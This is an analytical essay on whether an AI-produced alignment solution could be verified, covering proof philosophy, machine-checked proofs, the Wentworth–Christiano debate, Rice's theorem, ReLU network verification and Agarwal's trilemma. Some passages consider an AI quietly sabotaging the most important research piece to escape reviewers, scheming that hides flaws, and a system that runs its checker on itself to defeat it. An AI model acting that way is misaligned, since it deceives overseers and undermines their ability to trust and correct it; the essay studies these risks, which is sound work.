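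Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs that everyone can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anybody else, and his colleagues accept them because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, but is better because there is evidence that computers are reliable. The story also fits an AI that has produced good alignment research for years and then delivers a method nobody can follow. Its record supports some trust, but that record comes from work that people could check.

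Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people find out that something is a proof by surveying it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken changed the method of checking without changing the concept of proof. Teller and Tymoczko disagreed about proofs much as Carlsmith and the forum participant disagree about alignment. An advantage of Teller's view is that it describes Kempe's case simply. Kempe never had a proof, even while everyone who had read his argument thought he did, whereas O'Neil's definition, taken literally, would make his argument a proof for eleven years.

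In the 1970s, some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct as mathematicians prove theorems. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. A written proof alone isn't enough. Proofs about programs are long and dull, the paper argued, so nobody would do any of this for them. It also pointed out that people start with informal wishes, and that no formal procedure can guarantee that a specification captures them.

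Proof assistants have weakened the first argument, because a kernel checks the last step of a long proof as reliably as the first. They don't affect the argument about specifications, since a kernel checks only that a proof establishes the given statement.

James Fetzer, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), thought that De Millo and his co-authors had picked the wrong difference. Communities make mistakes about proofs, so their acceptance can't be what makes a proof valid. For Fetzer, the important difference is that a theorem concerns abstract objects, while a running program is a physical process. One can prove that a program gives the right result on an ideal machine that follows certain rules, but no proof can guarantee that a physical machine follows them. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided numbers wrongly. A program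 that relied on division could therefore give wrong results on that chip even if it had a flawless proof.

Fetzer's article provoked angry letters from computer scientists, some of whom protested that nobody held the view he was attacking. They could add that engineers always reason from a model of a bridge to the bridge itself, and that this is no reason to stop calculating. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that the calculation is only as reliable as the model.

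### Machine-written proofs in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports Alpöge's estimate that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

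A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.
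4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the export, which is inert, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

This is close to what Tymoczko worried about, but people don't have to take Claude's word for anything. They do have to accept that a proof can be correct without being understood. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. So the Lean community and the institute differed on whether the problem was solved, though neither doubted that the proof had passed the kernel's check.

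On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

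By late November, about 42% of the collection's main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The article also cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated Lean code is a useful signal only after it passes certain tests, and that in mid-November nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's collection, although the Riemann proof had passed them all.

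International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the collection includes a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This claim has outside support because it follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge proved. That proof does not show whether OpenAI's own argument is sound.

A paper's argument can also differ from its formal proof. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Someone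 who studied the paper because of its Lean proof would therefore have been reading an argument that no computer had checked.

### What carries over to alignment

The burden of convincing others carries over to alignment most easily, because it doesn't depend on the subject. A developer who claims to have an alignment method should supply grounds that outsiders can examine, and sceptics shouldn't have to find the flaw first. There is more reason to insist on this in alignment than in mathematics. The dispute over abc has run for fourteen years without endangering anyone, and OpenAI could withdraw three papers overnight without doing much harm.

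In mathematics, having a proof is also different from having had it checked. Wiles and Taylor had proved Fermat's Last Theorem before the referees finished reading. A solver needs an argument that others *can* check, which fits the forum participant's statement that solving includes having a way to verify. By that standard, a laboratory could solve alignment before any outsider confirmed it, but not if its only evidence was a hunch that happened to be right.

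The Riemann case suggests that people don't need to understand a solution to have good grounds for trusting it. That is encouraging for the plan to let an AI solve alignment, and it weakens the comparison with Aristotle, who could not check the quantum computer he had ordered. But mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis long before Claude worked on it. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement to put into Lean, so an AI could deliver a valid proof of the wrong property.

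A mathematical proof's guarantee for every case applies only partly to alignment. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers with rules for computing from them, so in principle a theorem could cover every input it might receive. Fetzer's gap between the theorem and the chip is then fairly small. The gap between the theorem and the world is much larger, because alignment also concerns what people intend and how the system's actions affect them, and a theorem can cover those only by making assumptions about them. For example, a proof that the honest assistant never misleads a nurse would need an assumption about how she interprets its answers.

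## Whether checking is easier than finding

In the LessWrong thread, the plan's defender said that verifying an alignment solution is "likely easier" than finding one. Many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku means trying many numbers against the rules, but checking a finished grid is trivial. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike states as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

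Wentworth thinks such examples prove little, because people pick them from the tasks that are easy to check. This generalises his point about NP in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The same objection applies to Wei's second example, because anyone can see that photos load, but nobody can tell at a glance whether an attacker could read private messages.

### The halting example

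Wentworth then offers a case where finding is easier. A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but telling whether somebody else's program halts can be much harder. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stop if it finds one, but nobody knows whether it will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

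Several commenters thought the comparison was unfair because it compares writing one program with judging all programs. The programs that are trivial to write are also trivial to check, since any program without loops or recursion must halt. One commenter suggested semiprimes, the products of two primes, as a better example. Multiplying two primes is easy, but someone given only the product has to factor it to see that it is a semiprime, and nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits.

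The maker's advantage here comes from knowing the factors. If the maker hands them over as a certificate, checking takes only one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

### Sending back what is unclear

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that most people's intuition comes from ordinary life and not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. People can tell that software is useful to them more easily than they can write it. People want to delegate work in all these situations, so Christiano thinks they bear on delegating work to AI.

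He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can just pile up twelve inches. A checker who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments, and perhaps a philosophical account of "tall", to verify it. But the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. Someone who asked for a program that halts can likewise reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

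This policy gives up completeness to protect soundness. The checker will reject some good piles and good programs, which does little harm to someone who needs only one. The policy works if some good solutions are clear enough to pass and no bad ones look equally clear.

Wentworth disputed the second condition. A checker can see when a pile is borderline and knows to send it back. An adversary looks for something that will fool both the checker and the checker's procedure, and the procedure has to work on every possible input. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, he expected almost nobody would feel competent to review. Catching fraud is easier than committing it only if investigators may miss most of it. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that software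 is secure.

Christiano answered that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He claimed only that investigators have a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not that they catch nearly all of it, and he thought that chance was enough for delegating to AI.

Whether a meaningful chance of catching sabotage is enough depends on how often the AI sabotages its work. Suppose reviewers catch each sabotaged piece with probability 0.1. An AI that sabotages 50 pieces will almost certainly get caught at least once (1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%, if the chances are independent), and its developers can then stop trusting it. An AI that sabotages only the most important piece escapes detection 90% of the time. In the deployment example above, a check had to pass no more than about 2% of misaligned systems. A meaningful chance of catching sabotage may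 therefore be enough to supervise routine research but not to approve the final method.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

Christiano conceded that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while the defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody points out a flaw, confirming it is usually easy, and AI systems could point flaws out. Leike makes the same argument in his talk. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will miss subtle bugs in it, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can judge whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it. Proposals for debate between AI systems also rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

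Christiano asked for a counterexample, software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect to notice such cases even if they were common, because recognising one would require a difficult check, so their apparent absence is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at the contest for obfuscated code in C. He also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people may be unable to tell when one lawyer has exposed a hole in another's case.

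Another commenter doubted the evidence from juries. Juries may fail because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them, and neither would show that jurors can't follow a good argument. Wentworth's inference needs jurors who sincerely apply the right criteria and still fail, and he offered no evidence that most jury failures happen this way.

Christiano also thought people could look for counterexamples more systematically than Wentworth allowed. They could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred, and they could try to construct some. In software they can also settle disputes by experiment, because someone who can't explain a vulnerability can still prove it exists by breaking in. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. He found that laypeople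 could recognise the attacks quickly once somebody pointed them out.

That contest is a better test than the one for obfuscated code, because a reviewer can reject a program for being baffling. In 2008, for example, entrants had to write a program that blacks out part of an image but secretly leaves some of the information in place. John Meacham won with a trick that is hard to spot but takes about a minute to explain. His program replaced every digit of a pixel's brightness with a zero. The image looked black, but a value of 7 had become 0 and 255 had become 000, so anyone who opened the file could still tell very dark areas from bright ones.

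The contest supports Christiano's claim in the case of short programs written by people. It is weaker evidence about a long research argument or a network with billions of parameters, where understanding the alleged flaw might take months. Breaking in is also a poor model for the worst alignment failures, because a critic who claims that a system would seize power can't safely prove it by giving the system an opportunity.

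Another commenter asked how confirming and fixing the flaws an AI reports, one after another, would ever give people good reason to believe that none remain. Suppose that a system has 20 flaws and that each search finds any given flaw with probability 0.9, independently of the others. One search finds all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and two searches together do so about 82% of the time (0.99^20). More searches would soon make a missed flaw unlikely, unless it is of a kind that none of them can detect, which scheming might well produce.

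### Kosoy's construction

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, made a more technical correction. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, and a question can have many different proof systems. Wentworth had shown that checking can be harder than finding if the proof system is fixed. Kosoy showed that this can't happen if the question is fixed and any sound and complete proof system is allowed. Her construction works as follows, with map colouring as the example:

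1. Take a question, such as whether three colours are enough for a map x, and a proof system S1 for it. Here a proof in S1 is a correct colouring.
2. Let A be an algorithm that returns an S1 proof for x if there is one and answers "nope" otherwise. For a map, A could try every colouring.
3. Define a new proof system, S2, in which every proof is a blank page. To check the blank page for x, the checker runs A on x and accepts if A finds an S1 proof.
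4. S2 is sound, because A returns only genuine S1 proofs. It is complete, because A finds one whenever one exists.
5. Checking in S2 takes no more work than finding a proof in S1, because the checker does nothing except run A.

Kosoy calls this part trivial. It amounts to the fact that NP includes every question in P, the class of questions a program can answer quickly. The interesting claim is that some questions have answers that can be checked quickly in some proof system but can't be found quickly in any. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

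The construction is little help to anyone who wants to delegate. A checker who runs A is like a manager who checks a report by doing all the research again. The checker also needs to have A and know that it works, but nobody has a procedure that reliably finds solutions to alignment.

Kosoy's construction doesn't refute the halting example either, because its finder and checker face the same x, whereas in the halting example the maker chooses which program to write. The table distinguishes four tasks covered by the words "generation" and "verification".

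| Task | Example with large numbers | Example with the honest assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Make something of one's own choosing | Multiply two primes | Design an assistant so that its honesty is easy to show |
| Answer a question that someone else set | Factor a given number | Find out whether a given assistant ever lies |
| Check an answer that has a certificate | Multiply the factors together | Follow a proof that it never lies, or read a lie it told |
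| Judge whatever arrives, without a certificate | Decide whether a number is a semiprime | Decide whether an unexplained assistant is honest |

Wentworth is right that making a design of one's own choosing can be much easier than judging whatever design is submitted. Christiano and Kosoy are right that checking a well-supported answer is often easier than finding it. These claims are compatible because a solver can stick to designs that are easy to understand, while a checker who has to judge every submission must also judge the ones that are hard to understand.

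### Faults that buyers don't notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth's best guess was that most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI come from Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. He offered this as his own model of Christiano, without claiming that Christiano would accept it.

Wentworth's main evidence in the post is the products in his own house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator, and researched it deeply, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work that is bad in ways they also don't notice.

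One commenter replied that a buyer with little time needs only a refrigerator worth having, not the best possible one. When this commenter researches popular products, most of the surprises are clever features they hadn't known about. A buyer who can't spot a refrigerator's faults couldn't build a better one either, so the household evidence doesn't show that finding is easier than checking. It does show that people can approve a product for years without noticing its faults, which is the more serious worry if they are approving an alignment method.

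When another commenter asked about NP, Wentworth argued that most real problems are outside it. He said he couldn't write down an exact test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values. Even if an AI gave him a proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

In another of his examples, 100 workers each build one part of a product, and it fails if any part is faulty. If each worker succeeds 99% of the time, the product works only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). After a failure, the probability that a particular worker was at fault is about 1.6%, compared with 1% beforehand. Everyone knows that the product failed, but the failure gives almost no evidence about any one worker's part. A failed alignment method with many components could be just as hard to learn from.

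### Outsourcing alignment research

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to plans like the one in the LessWrong thread. Wentworth describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position, because they don't know what they need or which questions to ask.

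John Wentworth imagines somebody asking GPT-3 whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model doesn't consider the question and only predicts what text would usually follow it. Researchers with interpretability tools confirm that the model is just predicting text, and their boss concludes that it isn't trying to deceive anyone and that its answer can be trusted. The researchers are right about what the model is doing, but its answer has nothing to do with whether the action is good. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that this kind of failure is worse than an obvious one because a client who doesn't notice it won't try to correct it, so trial and error can't fix it.

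Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this proves too much, since most white-collar jobs are outsourced intellectual work. Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually works because the client could have done the work, cares only about appearances, or is buying something standardised that other experts can judge. Paulson pointed out that Tim Cook couldn't have designed an iPhone and that Boeing's chief executive couldn't fully design a plane. Wentworth guessed that Boeing's planes are "wildly suboptimal" as a result. But everyone can see that the planes fly. If an adequate alignment method would be enough, what matters is whether people could tell an adequate one from a dangerous one.

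Another commenter argued that a non-expert can outsource even very difficult work if success is easy to see. John F. Kennedy could have offered a $500 million prize for a moon landing without knowing anything about rockets. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because there was then no standard method for testing whether a medicine worked. The commenter concluded that if nobody can verify an alignment solution, people shouldn't trust one from human researchers either.

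Steven Byrnes similarly argued that if people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea about alignment, then a plan for humans to solve the problem is doomed as well. Wentworth answered that people who want to outsource the problem usually haven't tried to understand it deeply, and that they would get better at judging solutions if they did. He therefore advises them to become more expert in alignment first, and says that even partial expertise helps. Human researchers also know which steps they found doubtful when developing their own method, which a reader of an AI's finished paper may not know.

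Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, agreed that researchers should work on alignment directly now, partly so that they can automate it later. He thought that if today's researchers would succeed with much more time, they would also be reasonably likely to succeed with access to many AIs of roughly human level. This is close to the reasoning in the LessWrong thread, but Karnofsky allowed that future alignment research might need such different skills that today's best researchers couldn't assess it.

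Simon Fischer noted that Wentworth's claim, taken literally, would prove that P equals NP. If people could never successfully outsource work they couldn't do themselves, anyone able to check an answer could also find it. Wentworth replied that complexity theory starts from an exact statement of the problem, while in practice outsourcing usually fails because the statement doesn't match what the client wants. Fischer mostly agreed. He thought outsourcing alignment is a problem because nobody can specify or verify a solution, which can be true even if checking is generally easier than finding.

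Kosoy later reviewed the post and defended the principle that checking is easier. She argued that if it were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong answer, and she doesn't think the world is like that. She thought a very cautious group might benefit from outsourcing if it moved one step at a time and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. But she worried that an AI trained to explain itself well on subjects that people can check might not do so on alignment. She also worried that a reckless company would ask its own AI for advice and carry out whatever reckless plan it proposed.

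### When AI does the checking

AI systems can also take over some of the checking. In an early experiment, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, put one deliberate error in each, and asked GPT-4 to check them. It found the error in 7. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The experiment also didn't test how well GPT-4 could write a correct paper on the same subjects, so it doesn't show whether checking was easier than writing. Liu and Shah could score the answers because they knew where the errors were, but nobody has a list of the errors in a new alignment method.

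How much AI helps also depends on what people ask it to check. According to *LLM verification* (2025), it takes little effort to verify whether a program passes a specific test, but a lot to verify whether it fulfils its specification or whether a human-written proof is sound. The article predicts that AI will help most with checks that take a lot of effort. It recommends that a model write a Lean proof and validate it, write tests and run them, or give a checklist to an independent model. The checklist is only as reliable as the model that applies it, while a Lean proof depends little on the model's judgement.

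AI can also produce solutions faster than checkers can verify them. Martin Monperrus, who writes on software engineering, argues that human code review works because authors and reviewers work at a similar pace. When AI writes the code, reviewers burn out, review less carefully and eventually approve changes without really checking them. Something similar has happened in mathematics, where most of the main results in OpenAI's collection still had no Lean proof weeks after publication.

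Large numbers of proposals are a problem even if the reviewers never tire. Suppose an AI delivers 1,000 alignment methods, of which 10 work, and a check passes every method that works and 2% of those that don't. About 30 methods pass, and 20 of them don't work. The check would need to be far stricter before anyone could rely on a pass.

### Asking for something checkable

Developers who use an AI for alignment research can ask it for a method whose justification they can follow and reject anything else, as Christiano suggests, so they don't have to judge whatever it sends. One commenter on Wentworth's halting post gave an example from web design. Checking that HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless is rather hard, so most websites accept only a simpler format from users, such as Markdown, which makes it much easier to ensure that what they write is harmless.

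For alignment, a restriction like this would give the AI a harder task than finding a method that works. The AI might have to reject a good method because it couldn't explain why the method was good, and nobody knows whether the remaining methods would include one that works on a superintelligence. The commenter pointed out that the restriction on websites also doesn't cover a site's own programmers, who still write raw code. Their colleagues review it but largely assume the programmers mean well, and the company relies on being able to fire or sue them if they don't.

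## Mathematical limits on verifying alignment

Asking an AI for a checkable solution is pointless if no check could succeed. Some writers conclude from theorems about computation that nobody can verify alignment in general. The theorems are true, but most concern a checker that has to judge every possible system, whereas a developer only has to verify the one they built.

### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It must concern what a program does, such as never telling a user a lie, rather than what its code looks like, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines.

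The proof uses Turing's result about halting. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever lies. For any program M and input i, they could write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on i and discard whatever it outputs.
2. Tell the user that 2 + 2 = 5.

The new program reaches step 2 only if M halts on i, so it lies exactly when M halts. The checker would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. If M searched for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the checker's verdict on the new program would show whether the conjecture is true. For any other property, the proof replaces step 2 with a program that differs in that property from one that never outputs anything.

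*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct way to make the checker fail. An AI system contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the system's own code. The system then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned", so the checker is wrong either way.

Rice's theorem therefore rules out a single procedure that always finishes and is correct about every program. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs. For example, it is trivial to prove that a program whose only line prints "2 + 2 = 4" never prints a false statement. A checker can also be correct about some programs and return "don't know" for the rest.

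A related result applies to individual systems. For any fixed set of true axioms, some programs never halt but can't be proved from those axioms to run forever. Otherwise a computer could decide whether any program halts by listing proofs until it found one that settled the case. Likewise, some honest systems can't be proved honest from those axioms. This is a reason to avoid such designs, but it isn't evidence that every capable system has this problem.

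*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes much further and concludes from undecidability that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Even if they do, people may still be able to verify what matters. A chess program can play moves no grandmaster would predict, while a few lines of code ensure it never plays an illegal one.

### Checking a neural network

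Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A neural network that does a fixed amount of computation for each answer always halts, and if its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2^L of them. But a 40-character question, at 8 bits per character, already allows 2^320 possible inputs, or about 2 × 10^96, which is too many to try in practice.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to check neural networks without trying inputs one by one. The paper covers networks built from ReLU nodes, which add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with 0.

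A simple example is a network with one input x, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output equal to their sum. A proof that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1 must cover infinitely many inputs, but it needs at most 2² = 4 cases, because each node either passes its total on or outputs 0. If only the first node passes its total on, the output is x, and if only the second does, the output is −x. Both are at most 1 in this range. The other two cases can occur only at x = 0, where the output is 0. The output therefore never exceeds 1 for any input in the range.

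Each case is an easy problem in linear arithmetic, but n nodes can produce up to 2^n cases. With 300 nodes that is about 2 × 10^90. Nobody knows a method that always avoids this growth, because a network can encode hard logic puzzles. An example from Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, amounts to setting four switches, a, b, c and d, so that three conditions hold:

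- a is on, b is on, or c is on.
- a is off, b is on, or c is off.
- b is off, c is on, or d is on.

Each switch has the value 1 when on and 0 when off. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if the first condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other conditions work the same way, with 1 − a in place of a for a switch that should be off. The network adds up the three results, so its output reaches 3 only if the switch settings solve the puzzle. For example, the output is 3 with b and c on, but 2 with every switch off.

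Puzzles of this kind, with any number of switches and conditions, are *NP-complete*, which means that they belong to NP and that a fast method for solving all of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. A fast method for determining whether any given ReLU network can produce a given output would solve all the puzzles, so it would also give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

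The proof also needs extra nodes to keep the inputs from taking values between on and off. Sälzer and Lange found that the nodes in Katz and colleagues' proof still allowed an input of 0.5. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, the time needed to solve the problem grows only as a power of the network's size.

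Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. If one does, the input itself is a certificate. The claim that no bad input exists is in the class coNP, and most computer scientists expect some true claims of this kind to have no short certificate. This difference appears even in a single layer of ReLU nodes. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether two different inputs ever give the same output is NP-complete, and that deciding that they never do is coNP-complete. A proof that an assistant never lies may therefore have to be extremely long.

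These results concern the hardest networks, and others can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues applied their program to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, from a prototype system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. The program proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. It also found an input for which a network's output differed from the table of advice it was meant to reproduce. It always needed to split far fewer than 300 nodes into cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the approach to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, likewise notes that splitting is often unnecessary.

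Computing time still rose steeply in some tests. Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to an input could change a network's advice. For one input, this took six seconds when they allowed changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours when they allowed changes of up to 0.1. These networks were also tiny compared with a language model, and their properties, unlike honesty, were easy to write as inequalities between numbers. The proofs covered only the advice, and they left for later work whether aircraft that followed it would avoid collisions.

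### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines results like these into a general claim about alignment. The first version, from March 2026, assumes that every system has an alignment score from 0 to 1 and counts a system as aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a stated tolerance. A verification procedure can then have three properties:

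- It is *sound* if every system it passes is aligned.
- It is *general* if it passes every aligned system and its verdict covers every possible input, without limit.
- It is *tractable* if its running time is at most some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that a verification procedure can have any two of soundness, generality and tractability, but not all three. Some pairs are easy to achieve. A procedure that rejects every system is sound and tractable, and one that passes every system is tractable and never rejects an aligned system. Checking every case in a ReLU network is sound and general but can take far too long.

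For each pair of properties, the paper has a separate lemma meant to show that the pair excludes the third. Any one of these lemmas would be enough to prove the trilemma, because each implies that the three properties can't occur together. Weaknesses in two of them therefore don't refute the trilemma, but they undermine Agarwal's claim to have found three independent barriers.

The most solid lemma is that a sound and general procedure can't be tractable. The argument relies on Katz and colleagues' result for ReLU networks, and on Rice's theorem for language models that can reason step by step without limit. It is convincing if the procedure has to judge every system correctly. Limiting the inputs, as Agarwal suggests, isn't enough in general to make sound verification tractable, because the problems Sälzer and Lange describe stay hard even when every input lies between 0 and 1. Sound verification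 can be tractable if the procedure is allowed to reject some aligned systems.

According to another lemma, a sound and tractable procedure can't be general, because two systems could give the same output on *every* input and still differ in alignment. Such pairs are easy to make, since swapping two nodes in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal arrangement but none of its outputs. It is harder to show that one of the pair could be aligned and the other not. Agarwal's main examples are systems that behave identically only in training. In one, an agent trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the end of the level learned to go to the end, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. An agent that had learned to fetch the coin would have behaved identically in training but differently when the coin was moved, so the two agents don't give the same output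 on every input.

The assumptions also contradicted each other, so no definition of alignment satisfies them all. One was that alignment depends only on what a system computes, and another was that it can differ between systems that compute exactly the same thing.

According to the remaining lemma, a general and tractable procedure can't be sound. A checker with limited time can test a system on only finitely many inputs, and another system could give the same outputs on those inputs but misbehave on others. This is a serious limit on behavioural tests, but the checker in Agarwal's definition receives the system itself and can read its weights. For example, neither hidden node in the two-node network above can output a negative number, so the sum is never negative. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing the network on any of them.

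Reading the weights can also quickly prove a bound that is looser than necessary. If x is between −1 and 1, each hidden node outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This method, called bound propagation, is sound and fast, but it can't confirm the true limit of 1 because it bounds each node separately, and the two nodes never output 1 together.

In a revised version from May 2026, Agarwal describes two barriers and replaces generality with completeness. Alignment now depends only on the outputs a system gives to its inputs, so the revision drops the claim about identical systems, and the objection to that claim no longer applies. The objection about questions still applies because the theorem on finite evidence counts only the checker's questions, even though the checker receives the whole system and Agarwal's own example, bound propagation, uses the weights.

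The revised trilemma also still requires a correct verdict on every system over the full range of inputs, so no regulator could judge every AI system quickly and without error. Someone trying to solve alignment needs only one capable system with a proof of alignment, or one method that always produces systems with such proofs. They can discard any design that is too obscure to check, as Christiano suggested.

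Today's developers have less freedom than this reply implies. They choose a network's structure and training data, but training sets the weights, and nobody picks them to make a proof easy. A trained network could be one of the hard cases. The theorems don't show that it is, but developers have no general reason to expect an easy one.

### Building from parts with proved properties

Melo and colleagues respond by choosing a design that makes the proof possible. They start from a finite set of components and operations with a proved property. If every permitted way of combining them preserves that property, every system built this way also has it, so nobody needs a procedure that can check arbitrary systems.

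Halting is their clearest example of such a property. A layer of a neural network always finishes its computation, so a finite stack of layers does too. Alignment is harder to preserve. Suppose one component writes only true sentences and another shortens them. The first writes "The drug is safe below 10 milligrams", and the second cuts this to "The drug is safe". A patient who relied on the shortened sentence could die, even though neither component added any information.

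Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that works on any model that halts. It uses a *judge function*, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. The user never receives an answer that the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the model. But they assume a suitable judge is available, and say that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

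An AI agent runs a model in a loop, so it might never stop. Melo and colleagues propose forcing it to stop, for instance with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest reducing the agent's reward by a penalty that grows with time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. The counter works regardless of the agent's goals, but the penalty works only if the agent pursues the reward it was given, which is part of what needs proving. Another problem is that a judge examining one step at a time could approve fifty small bank transfers that together empty an account.

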